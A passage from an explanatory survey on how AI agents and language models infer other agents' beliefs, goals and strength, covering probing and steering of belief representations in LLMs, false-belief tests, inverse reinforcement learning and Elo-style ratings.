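The single-partner agent's second place is surprising because it never had a reason to tell partners apart. This is likely because a partner's movements leave a trace in a recurrent memory whether or not the trace is useful. Some of the information in the full agent's memory could be there for the same reason, and this study's control, a probe fitted to random numbers, cannot rule that out. The way the full agent divided the work is better evidence that it used what it stored.

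A further experiment strengthened the evidence linking memory to behaviour. The researchers trained an agent on 600-step episodes, half of which included a change of partner at an unpredictable moment. In the tests, they always replaced a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving with its opposite at step 300. Soup production recovered after the change in all three kitchens tested. The agent mostly assigned the first partner to ingredients and the second to serving. On a two-dimensional map, its memory states moved from the region typical of the first kind of partner towards the region typical of the second. Nobody altered the memory to see whether the assignments would change too, though Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related test in which an agent starts with the memory from an earlier episode.

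Finally, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained "blind" agents that perceived only their own square, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners prepared ingredients, and the researchers varied the partners' competence by making some of their actions random. With new partners, the blind agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. The researchers conclude that the blind agents developed internal models of their partners. But they report only soup counts for these agents, and a general policy for coping with unreliable partners might also produce more soup.

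The study's central finding was that partner models were clearest when the agent could influence what its partner did. This applies only in part to passive prediction. A forecaster without influence should still encode its partner's speeds, because errors about them make its forecasts worse. But it has less evidence to learn from. If a partner only ever serves, its speed with ingredients never affects a forecast, whereas an agent with influence can give it the ingredients and find out how fast it is.

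### Why predicting text calls for models of people

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, this is its only task. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that inferring what an author is like helps with this prediction, because people's beliefs and desires shape their intentions, which in turn shape what they write. Someone who writes that rutabagas are sentient probably holds other unusual views, and a network that can predict those views will make fewer errors in continuing the text. In the earlier formula for the best forecast, z now stands for what the author is like, and a for the next token.

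Language models can make similar inferences about new data. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests them on sequences from hidden Markov models, simple processes that move between unobserved states and emit a symbol at each step. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The language models predicted almost optimally. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from the language models' activations far better than controls did, and changing the corresponding part of the activations changed the predictions.

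Those probabilities describe the observer's own uncertainty. Following a story about people also requires representing the characters' beliefs, because a character may believe something the reader knows is false.

Ordinary text is full of sentences like "Anna thinks the cup is blue", while ToMnet's grid worlds contained no words for beliefs. This difference matters for any claim about learning without labels, because text already contains many descriptions of what people think and want, even though nobody labels it separately.

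### Reading and steering a character's belief

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looks for representations of a character's beliefs in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. In one of the stories, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or does not. The story ends with a statement about which milk the pitcher contains. Each statement has one label for whether it is true and another for whether Noor believes it.

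The researchers fitted a separate probe to each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Many of the probes predicted whether the statement was true. Most predicted whether the character believed it no better than chance, but those for a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

That figure suggests that the best heads hold the result of combining two facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. Noor believes the true statement if she saw the swap and the false one if she did not. If a head held the two facts only separately, no straight-line boundary could classify more than three of the four combinations correctly, so a linear probe would reach at most 75% when all four are equally common.

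Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate while the model answered questions about characters' beliefs. The figures below show how often the model answered correctly when the character's belief was true, when it was false, and in both versions of the same story.

| Model and steering direction | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
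| Mistral-7B, random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B, "the character believes it" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B, "the character believes it and it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, "the character believes it and it is false" | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Steering along the direction from the probe for the character's belief alone had almost no effect, so a direction can predict a belief well without controlling the model's answer. Steering along the direction that separated the character's belief from the facts had a large effect. It nearly doubled the share of stories for which Mistral got both answers right, but hardly changed that share for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek result suggests that steering mostly made that model more likely to attribute false beliefs, regardless of what the character had seen.

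The same direction had some effect on other tasks. In Mistral, it raised accuracy from 0.30 to 0.40 when the model had to predict what a character with a false belief would do, and from 0.22 to 0.38 when it had to infer a false belief from an action. In the second task, accuracy for true beliefs fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

### How a model looks up who believes what

Steering can show that a direction matters without explaining how the model arrives at its answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill an opaque container. For instance, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. At first, neither character sees what the other does. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds.

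The researchers found that the model tags each character, object and drink according to whether it comes first or second in the story. It then finds the answer in two steps:

1. At the word for each drink, the model stores that drink's tag together with the tags of the character and the object that belong with it. When a question asks about Carla and the cup, their tags lead to the matching entry, and the model retrieves the tag for "second drink".
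2. The model uses this tag to find the second drink in the story and retrieves the word itself, "coffee".

They call each step a lookback, because an attention head at a later token finds an earlier one through a tag that both hold.

An interchange experiment tested the second step. The original story mentioned beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer was "coffee". Another story had the characters in the reverse order and new drinks, and its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activity at the final token from this other story into the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as one would expect if the activity already held the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the right answer to neither story. The activity at those layers represented "the first drink",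 which was beer in the original story.

Another lookback handles what characters can see. When the story included a sentence saying that Bob could observe Carla's actions, the model formed a tag for this relation at that sentence and later used it to bring information about Carla into its answer about Bob. When Prakash and colleagues copied the activity at that sentence from a story where Bob could observe Carla into one where he could not, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They could not fully determine what the model retrieves in this step. They ran their experiments on 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, and found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

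### Separating belief from reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts when the two conflict. Looking up what Carla put in the cup does not explain this separation. They used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Most of their experiments used base models (models that have had only pretraining) from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

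They found that the model stores the colour in one small part of its activity, which they call a value slot. At the point of the question, the model uses another part, which they call a router, to select whose colour to report. The value slot is the same whether the text states a belief or leaves the model to infer it from what a character saw. Interventions they trained on one kind of belief also controlled the other, at 74 to 97% of full strength in the base models. Only inferred beliefs depended on what the character saw. Changing which painter a character had watched changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases.

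The model also used the value slot to answer questions about the actual colour. Interventions trained to change its answers about Anna's belief changed its answers about the actual colour almost as strongly, at 87 to 95% of full strength. The slot therefore does not determine whether the model reports a belief or a fact.

A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activity at the colour word classified the colour as belonging to a belief or to reality with perfect accuracy, while probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance. This gave a misleading impression, because the part of that activity that controlled the answer did not separate belief from reality.

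The models separate belief from reality at the end of the question. By default, they completed "The cup is" with the actual colour. Steele and colleagues copied in a small part of the activity from another text, which stated a belief about a different object and colour. In every case, the model then reported the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour from the other text. The copied activity therefore carried an instruction to report a belief, but no colour. A separate router selected reality, and swapping the two routers recovered at most 28% of the effect.

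They also removed the routers from ordinary runs, with nothing copied in. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced it on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model normally relies on these routers. However, the tests all used a few sentence patterns with one-word answers, and did not test whether the model could predict what a character would do.

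In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report the same arrangement for fiction, counterfactuals and statements about other times. If they are right, the router generally tracks the context in which something holds, and tracking beliefs is one use of it.

### Correct answers and surface patterns

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether answering false-belief questions correctly requires a model of minds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on forty false-belief stories, newly written so that no model could have memorised them, and found that it solved about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman replied with small changes that should make the stories easier. In a standard version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character can see the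 popcorn. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that the character believes the bag is full of chocolate.

The same survey describes a different weakness, in predicting what a character will do from what she knows. In one story, the reader is told that a can of crisps has gone mouldy, and Mary takes it to the till. Models correctly answer that Mary does not know about the mould, but often predict that she will report it. Zhu and colleagues tabulate results that show a similar gap in GPT-4. It answered correctly in both versions of 97% of stories when asked what a character believed, 79% when asked to predict the character's action, and 40% when asked to infer the belief from an action. The last task is closest to what an observer like ToMnet has to do.

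All of these results date from 2024 or earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests. In one part of *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark built around explicit models of belief, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96.3 on false-belief tasks and GPT-5 scored 88.9, while the smaller open model Gemma 3 27B scored 48.3.

Results vary more when a model has to act on its understanding. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to cause others to form particular beliefs. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5's success rate was about 25 percentage points higher than people's, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released the same year as GPT-5, were 18 and 21 points lower than people's.

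Recent models also do better on altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on the same principles as Ullman's, because newer models might have seen the originals in training. They compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. The reasoning models were consistently more robust to changes in the story and the prompt. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, and doubt that the models have acquired a new form of reasoning about minds.

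Smaller open models still depend heavily on wording. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 of them on 192 short passages. In one, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is either present or away. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the end of a sentence about David. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether he had seen the move. On average, the models were right 56.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people.

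The models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it described David looking for the wine. People showed the same tendency to about the same degree. This is probably because writers often use "thinks" when the thought is doubtful or wrong, a pattern a network can learn from text. But people responded much more strongly than any of the models to what the character had seen.

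Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, found a more revealing error in OLMo 2 13B, one of the best of these models. When they asked about the character who had moved the object and therefore always knew where it was, the model's answers still shifted with what the other character had seen. A reader who separately tracked what each character knew would not make this mistake.

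The evidence fits neither side of the original dispute well. The interventions show that models with 7 billion parameters or more can compute what a character could have seen and keep this separate from the facts. A story's surface wording cannot explain this ability. Steele and colleagues randomised the order of the clauses in their texts and included two colours whenever the model had to infer a belief or separate it from reality, so a model could not succeed in those cases by repeating the last colour or the only one. But a mechanism for assigning facts to perspectives is only part of a theory of mind, which must also connect beliefs with desires and actions. Researchers still mostly cannot run such experiments on the internal workings of the leading models, so the evidence for theory of mind in those models is largely behavioural.

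### What pretraining supplies and what later training adds

Zhu and colleagues, like Prakash and colleagues, tested only models that had been trained to follow instructions after pretraining, so their results alone cannot show that predicting text was enough. Steele and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested base models, whose value slots and routers formed during pretraining.

Trott and colleagues reached a compatible result by studying behaviour. Across their 41 models, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction training made no significant difference. The base version of OLMo 2 13B was among the best performers. Posing the task as a question, the format used in instruction training, raised the instruction-trained models' average accuracy by only about three percentage points.

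Large models also needed enough training text. Rivière and colleagues tested versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia saved at different points in pretraining. The Pythia models, which had seen roughly a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved late in pretraining, but they beat chance on false beliefs only when the sentence contained a word such as "thinks". They did worse than chance when the sentence instead described the character looking for the object. Later training on example answers and human preferences markedly improved the 13-billion-parameter model on this second wording, which is the better test because it gives no hint.

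Results from a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, appear at first to contradict this. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out interpretability research, and one of its projects examined this model. Each prompt contained a person's mistaken belief, for example that James thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and a question about either what James believes or where the final is. Disabling one attention head cut accuracy on the belief questions from 0.86 to 0.34 but barely changed the model's general ability to predict text. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 1.00.

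The ability to report James's belief appeared early in pretraining, and the ability to give the fact instead when asked for it came later. This result is compatible with that of Rivière and colleagues because the tasks differ. The prompt states what James believes, so the model only has to repeat it, whereas it has to infer David's belief about the wine from his absence. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that GPT, Gemini and Claude models also confuse beliefs and facts.

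How much later training appears to add also depends on the prompt. In the study by Steele and colleagues, base models often repeated the most recent colour when asked about reality, until the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. The examples did not change the models' weights, so the ability must already have been there. Instruction training can make such an ability easier to elicit, so an improvement in test scores does not by itself show that the training created it.

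Some later training teaches models about partners directly. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to produce ten internal vectors before it reasons about its next move. Its partner during training was another copy of the same model. The loss was one minus the average cosine similarity between the ten vectors and vectors taken from the partner's actual reasoning, with no reward for the task. Training therefore relied on access to the partner's reasoning, which passive observers normally lack.

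In Overcooked, this raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. A version trained to write out its partner's reasoning in words scored 97.6, and one that received the partner's real intentions scored 117.7. In a negotiation game, the share of successful deals rose from 62% to 71%. The training also helped against opponents, raising the model's success rate from 87.4% to 93.5% in a game where it had to intercept a coded message between two other players.

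## Inferring another agent's reward from its choices

An observer trained to predict actions may learn to distinguish agents by their goals, as ToMnet's embedding did, but its training doesn't require it to express those goals as rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning explicitly expresses them as rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high return. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) defines the inverse problem as inferring a reward function R from a policy π that an agent has computed from R.

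Psychologists use the related term inverse planning for the way people understand each other. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* proposes that people use mental models of other agents to infer the intentions, beliefs and desires behind an action. In Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, people could infer from a single ambiguous movement whether a stranger intended to cooperate or compete.

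### Updating on a choice

Both methods need a rule that links reward to choice. The most common is the softmax rule, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also used in their model of the infant videos:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is again the action's expected return, given the reward function R, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The precision β, like efficiency in that model, sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. With two actions, the agent picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where gap is the difference between their expected returns.

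Suppose a neighbour wants either berries, which grow to the left, or nuts, which grow to the right. At each step, moving towards the food it wants is worth 1 more than moving away, and β is 1. A neighbour that wants berries then steps left with probability 0.73, and one that wants nuts steps left with probability 0.27. If both goals are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the neighbour wants berries at 0.73 after one step left, 0.88 after two and 0.95 after three. If only one neighbour in ten wants berries, that probability is 0.23 after one step left and 0.69 after three.

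The observer forecasts the next move by averaging over the two goals, using the earlier formula for the best forecast with the reward function in place of z. If both goals start out equally likely, an observer who has seen one step left expects another with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61.

### Many rewards for one policy

The example had only two candidate rewards. Without such a shortlist, a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. This set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

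Ng and Russell worked out the whole set for agents that always act optimally and whose reward depends only on the state they are in. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives their condition for an agent that always takes action a₁. For every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the return from each state if the agent keeps to its policy. The condition therefore requires that no other action leads, on average, to better states.

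Suppose there are only two states, a berry patch and bare ground, and the agent can go to either at each step. If it always goes to the patch, the condition reduces to R(patch) ≥ R(ground). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 100 and 99, or −1 and −5.

Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. They preferred rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, and they penalised large rewards. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the first rule gives the patch 1 and the ground −1, however mild the agent's actual preference. The rule makes the problem solvable, but the inferred size of the preference comes from the rule, not the agent's behaviour.

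### Opposite goals

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where the observer must also infer how rational the agent is. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer can learn only the resulting policy, p(R), from the agent's behaviour.

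A neighbour that always walks to the berries might want berries and plan well, or it might hate berries and always choose the action with the worst return. If the first agent has reward R and a planner p that maps rewards to policies, the second has reward −R and planner −p, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the two agents act alike in every situation. The neighbour might instead have zero reward and a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward. An observer would forecast the same behaviour for all three, but a helper should bring berries to the first and keep them away from the second. The helper cannot find out which one it faces by watching the neighbour for longer or in more places.

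Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second and third agents, even if they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the rational agent and its opposite are about equally simple. The zero-reward explanation is close to the simplest possible. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward can produce the policy with one more instruction, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The zero-reward explanation adds almost nothing to that description.

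The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the agent's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of such people would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code.

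An agent that acts on the wrong reward can have high regret, which is the return it loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper that knows nothing about the reward does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. For example, if a helper chooses between two options, each worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other rule guarantees less.

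They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The modest assumption that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the berry-hater that always walks to the berries, but it would not show how biased an agent is.

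### How much an agent wants something

The softmax rule with a positive β also excludes the berry-hater, but it does not determine the scale of the rewards. An agent that picks berries over nuts 73% of the time could have a reward gap of 1 and a β of 1, or a gap of 0.5 and a β of 2, because only the product of the two affects its choices.

An observer can still compare a single agent's desires if the agent's precision, β, stays the same. If the agent picks berries over nuts 73% of the time and nuts over roots 88% of the time, the second gap in reward is twice the first, whatever β is. The same comparison doesn't work between agents whose precision is unknown. Suppose Ada picks berries over nuts 73% of the time and Ben does so 88% of the time. If both have a precision of 1, Ada's gap is 1 and Ben's is 2. But if Ben's precision is 4 and Ada's is still 1, his gap is only 0.5, so Ada cares more.

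Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by a positive number does not change the order of its preferences, so Armstrong and Mindermann consider this rescaling unproblematic. It is unproblematic for an observer that predicts or serves only one agent. But a helper with one basket of berries for Ada and Ben must put their rewards on a common scale before it can give the basket to whoever would gain more or try to make their gains equal.

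The helper could assume that everyone chooses equally precisely, or score each person's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 1. These assumptions can favour different people, and the helper cannot tell from the observed choices which is right. Dividing the berries equally by number avoids the comparison but ignores how much each person wants them. Any notion of fairness that depends on strength of desire therefore needs an assumption that the helper does not get from prediction.

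### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

Different environments can resolve part of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which leads to a form of softmax choice. For these agents, the rewards that fit a policy are

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and V can be any function of the state.

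For example, suppose V is 10 at the berry patch and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Adding the two V terms to an agent's reward makes it lose 9 on entering the patch and gain 10 on leaving. If it leaves one step later, that gain is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the time of entry, so the changes cancel out and the policy stays the same. If the agent discounts the future with γ = 0.5, the gain is worth only 5, too little to offset the loss, so the agent visits the patch less.

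Rewards that lead to the same choices under one discount factor can lead to different choices under another. Cao and colleagues showed that observing an agent with the same rewards act under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine those rewards up to a constant. But this works only if the observer knows the precision β. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the policy unchanged in every environment, so Ada and Ben's problem remains.

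Knowing an agent's specific biases also helps an observer infer its reward. Suppose a neighbour takes 3 berries today over 5 tomorrow, but prefers 5 berries in eleven days to 3 in ten. If it divides each reward by one plus the delay in days, today's choice is between 3 and 2.5, and the later choice is between 0.27 and 0.42, so the same liking for berries explains both. An observer that assumes a constant discount factor would have to treat one of the choices as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers such biases together with preferences, and another method that starts with a nearly rational planner and learns how the agent departs from it.

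Skalse (2025) argues in the thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model, whatever biases it assumes, can fully capture how people's preferences lead to their behaviour. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse derives exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferences go wrong.

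An observer can also assume that agents resemble one another. If it knows how precisely most people choose, it can use that as a starting estimate for Ben, and revise it if Ben is erratic even in choices where almost everyone wants the same thing. Facial expressions provide further evidence. A neighbour that walks to the berries and grimaces at every mouthful may not like them. But as with choices, the observer needs an assumption about what expressions mean, and they have no common scale across agents.

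### When prediction needs no reward

An observer that only forecasts behaviour does not have to choose between rewards that imply the same policy. Neither does a player who wants a best response to an opponent whose policy stays fixed, because the player only needs to know what the opponent will do in each situation.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that learns a policy nearly as good as an expert's, judged by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as berries eaten and steps walked. A learner that matches the expert's discounted average of each feature then earns the same return as the expert, whatever the weights are.

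An inferred reward is useful when the situation changes. If a hedge grows across the usual path to the berries, the neighbour's past steps may not be enough to predict what it will do next, but an estimate of what it wants can help. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that a learned reward remains a useful basis when the learner's problem differs mildly from the observed agent's, for instance by having additional states. A network trained in enough different situations might predict the detour without an explicit reward, but a helper also has to know which outcomes would be better for the neighbour. Skalse points out that inferred preferences used for helping must match the agent's true intentions, whereas for imitation they only need to help the learner copy the behaviour.

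### Asking what goal would explain the same action

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling, a method in which an agent uses its own policy to infer what another player wants. The policy is a network that takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other player's goal, and outputs action probabilities. To interpret the other player, the agent runs the same network from that player's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the estimated goal, usually ten times per step, to make the action that player just took more probable. The network's weights change only at the end of each game, when reinforcement learning updates them to increase the agent's own reward.

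The researchers compared this agent with four others. One had no model of the other player. Two learned to predict the other player's next action, one with the same network that chose its own actions and one with a separate network. The fourth received the other player's true goal.

In the first game, two players collected coins of three colours on an 8 × 8 grid. Each had a secret goal colour, and both received the same reward at the end. This was the square of the number of coins collected in the first player's colour, plus the square of the number in the second player's, minus the square of the number in the third colour. Collecting all four coins of each goal colour and none of the third would earn 32, while collecting all twelve coins would earn only 16. The Self Other-Modeling agent collected clearly more coins of its partner's colour than of the third colour. The two predictors forecast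 about half of their partner's moves correctly but collected their partner's colour and the third colour equally often, so they had not learned to use their partner's goal.

In the second game, the players competed for scarce ingredients, and only one could complete its recipe. The Self Other-Modeling agent won about 75 to 80% of games against each of the three agents that weren't told the other player's goal, but clearly lost to the agent that was. In the third game, one player had to stand on a switch to hold open the door to the other's goal. The agent's advantage over the predictors was smaller in this game, partly because it needed more steps to work out the other player's goal. Across the three games, it had inferred the correct goal by the end of about 60 to 80% of episodes.

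The designers gave the agent a list of possible goals and a separate input for the other player's goal, so it did not have to discover for itself what a goal is. They trained it with opponents and partners that pursued goals much as it did, so it could use its own policy as a model of how the other player plans. This avoids the problem of opposite goals but could mislead the agent about a player that plans differently, a case Raileanu and colleagues left to future work. The agent had no social preference. It collected its partner's coins because they added to the shared reward, and in the recipe game it used the same kind of inference to win.

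In a related proposal, an agent estimates others' rewards from its own experience of reward. This goes further because the agent models others using its own likes and dislikes as well as its own way of acting.

### Inferring how much others care about each other

In the coin game, the hidden goal was a colour. An observer may also want to know how much weight another agent gives to other people's rewards. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, modelled how people infer this from binary dictator games, in which a chooser picks one of two ways to pay itself and a passive recipient. The recipient cannot retaliate within the game. A simple version of their model gives each option the value

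U = s·x + a·y − e·max(y − x, 0) − g·max(x − y, 0)

where x is the chooser's payoff and y is the recipient's. The weights stand for self-interest (s), altruism (a), envy at being behind (e) and guilt at being ahead (g). The full versions also include exponents, which let a payoff or gap twice as large count for more or less than twice as much. The observer starts with a probability distribution over the weights and updates it after each choice, using a softmax rule with a temperature τ, the inverse of precision.

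One choice rarely identifies a motive. Suppose a person with s = 1 and τ = 1 chooses between 3 points for each player and a split of 4 for themselves and 1 for the other player. An altruist with a = 0.75 and a person with no altruism but g = 0.5 would both choose the equal split with probability 0.62. If the unequal option is instead 2 points for themselves and 5 for the other player, the altruist chooses it with probability 0.62 and the person with g = 0.5 with probability 0.27. Observing choices across varied payoffs can therefore distinguish motives that lead to the same behavior in a single game.

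In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer characters and predicted their choices. The characters were utilitarian, selfish, competitive or masochistic, but the model described each one using only estimated weights on self-interest and altruism. Its total loss in predicting the participants' answers was 5,811, compared with 10,684 for a version that did not learn, 12,058 for one that used only the last choice, and 13,272 for random guessing. Stanley and colleagues also tried more than 15,000 models that sorted characters into a few fixed types, and the best of these had a loss of about 8,470. In this task, gradually adjusting the weights matched people's predictions better than choosing among types.

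In the second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting, with every payoff drawn at random from 1 to 5. The researchers compared 526 utility functions, and the best had seven parameters: the four weights and three exponents. These were the average weights for the choosers and for the predictors' initial beliefs about them:

| Weight | Choosers | Predictors' initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|
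| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The predictors were right that self-interest would dominate, but they expected more envy than guilt, and the choosers showed more guilt than envy. Stanley and colleagues report that choosers weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as the other person's. That figure is an average of individual ratios among 30 participants, after excluding those with negative weights. A few people with very little altruism can raise such an average considerably. In the same group, self-interest made up an average of 75.5% of the two weights combined, which corresponds to a ratio of about three to one.

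The weights also depend on the assumed equation. When the researchers added a second utility function, which measures gains and losses relative to a payoff of 3, it fitted 37 of the 73 participants better than the first. In simulations of the seven-parameter model with 60 choices per person, the correlation between true and recovered values was 0.83 for self-interest and 0.86 for altruism, but below 0.4 for two of the exponents.

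The problem of scale appears here too, because doubling all four weights and the temperature in the simple equation leaves every choice probability unchanged. The balance between a person's self-interest and altruism is therefore easier to interpret than a claim that one person cares twice as much as another. Stanley and colleagues added a small penalty on the parameters to help the fit settle on one solution.

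The researchers also checked whether participants assumed that others were like themselves. The correlations between participants' own weights and their initial beliefs about others' weights were all between −0.07 and 0.08, and none was significant. This is consistent with Self Other-Modeling, which assumes that others pursue their goals as the observer would but allows their goals to differ from the observer's.

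## Inferring another agent's power and influence

An observer needs to know what two neighbours can do, as well as what they want, to predict which will eat when both reach the last berry bush at once. The 2018 LessWrong post suggests that an agent might infer others' power by learning to predict them. "Power" covers at least three quantities. Strength is how likely an agent is to win a contest, control is how far it can determine what happens next, and influence is how much its actions change what others do. A neighbour that wins every fight over the berry patch but is confined behind a fence has strength but little control. A weak neighbour whose alarm call makes all the others run away has influence without strength.

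### Strength in contests

Strength can be estimated from results alone. The Bradley–Terry model gives each contestant i a positive strength sᵢ and predicts

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The Elo system for rating chess players uses the same formula with s = 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating. If a draw counts as half a win, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

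A player who leads by 200 points has an expected score of 76%, and one who leads by 400 points has an expected score of 91%.

After each game, the player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets the step size. With K = 20, a player with a 400-point lead gains 1.8 points by winning and loses 18.2 by losing. When there are no draws, this update reduces the cross-entropy loss on the result. The system therefore learns a hidden attribute, the rating, from a prediction objective, without anyone labelling a player as strong.

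Ratings only measure strength relative to other players, since adding 100 points to everyone's rating leaves every forecast unchanged. They also cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. If all three win equally often in these matchups, the best-fitting ratings are equal and predict 50% for every pair.

### Skill inside a chess network

The Elo system rates each chess player's strength with a number. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a network would form such an estimate without a component dedicated to it. Karvonen trained small language models only to predict the next character in the move records of 16 million online games between people.

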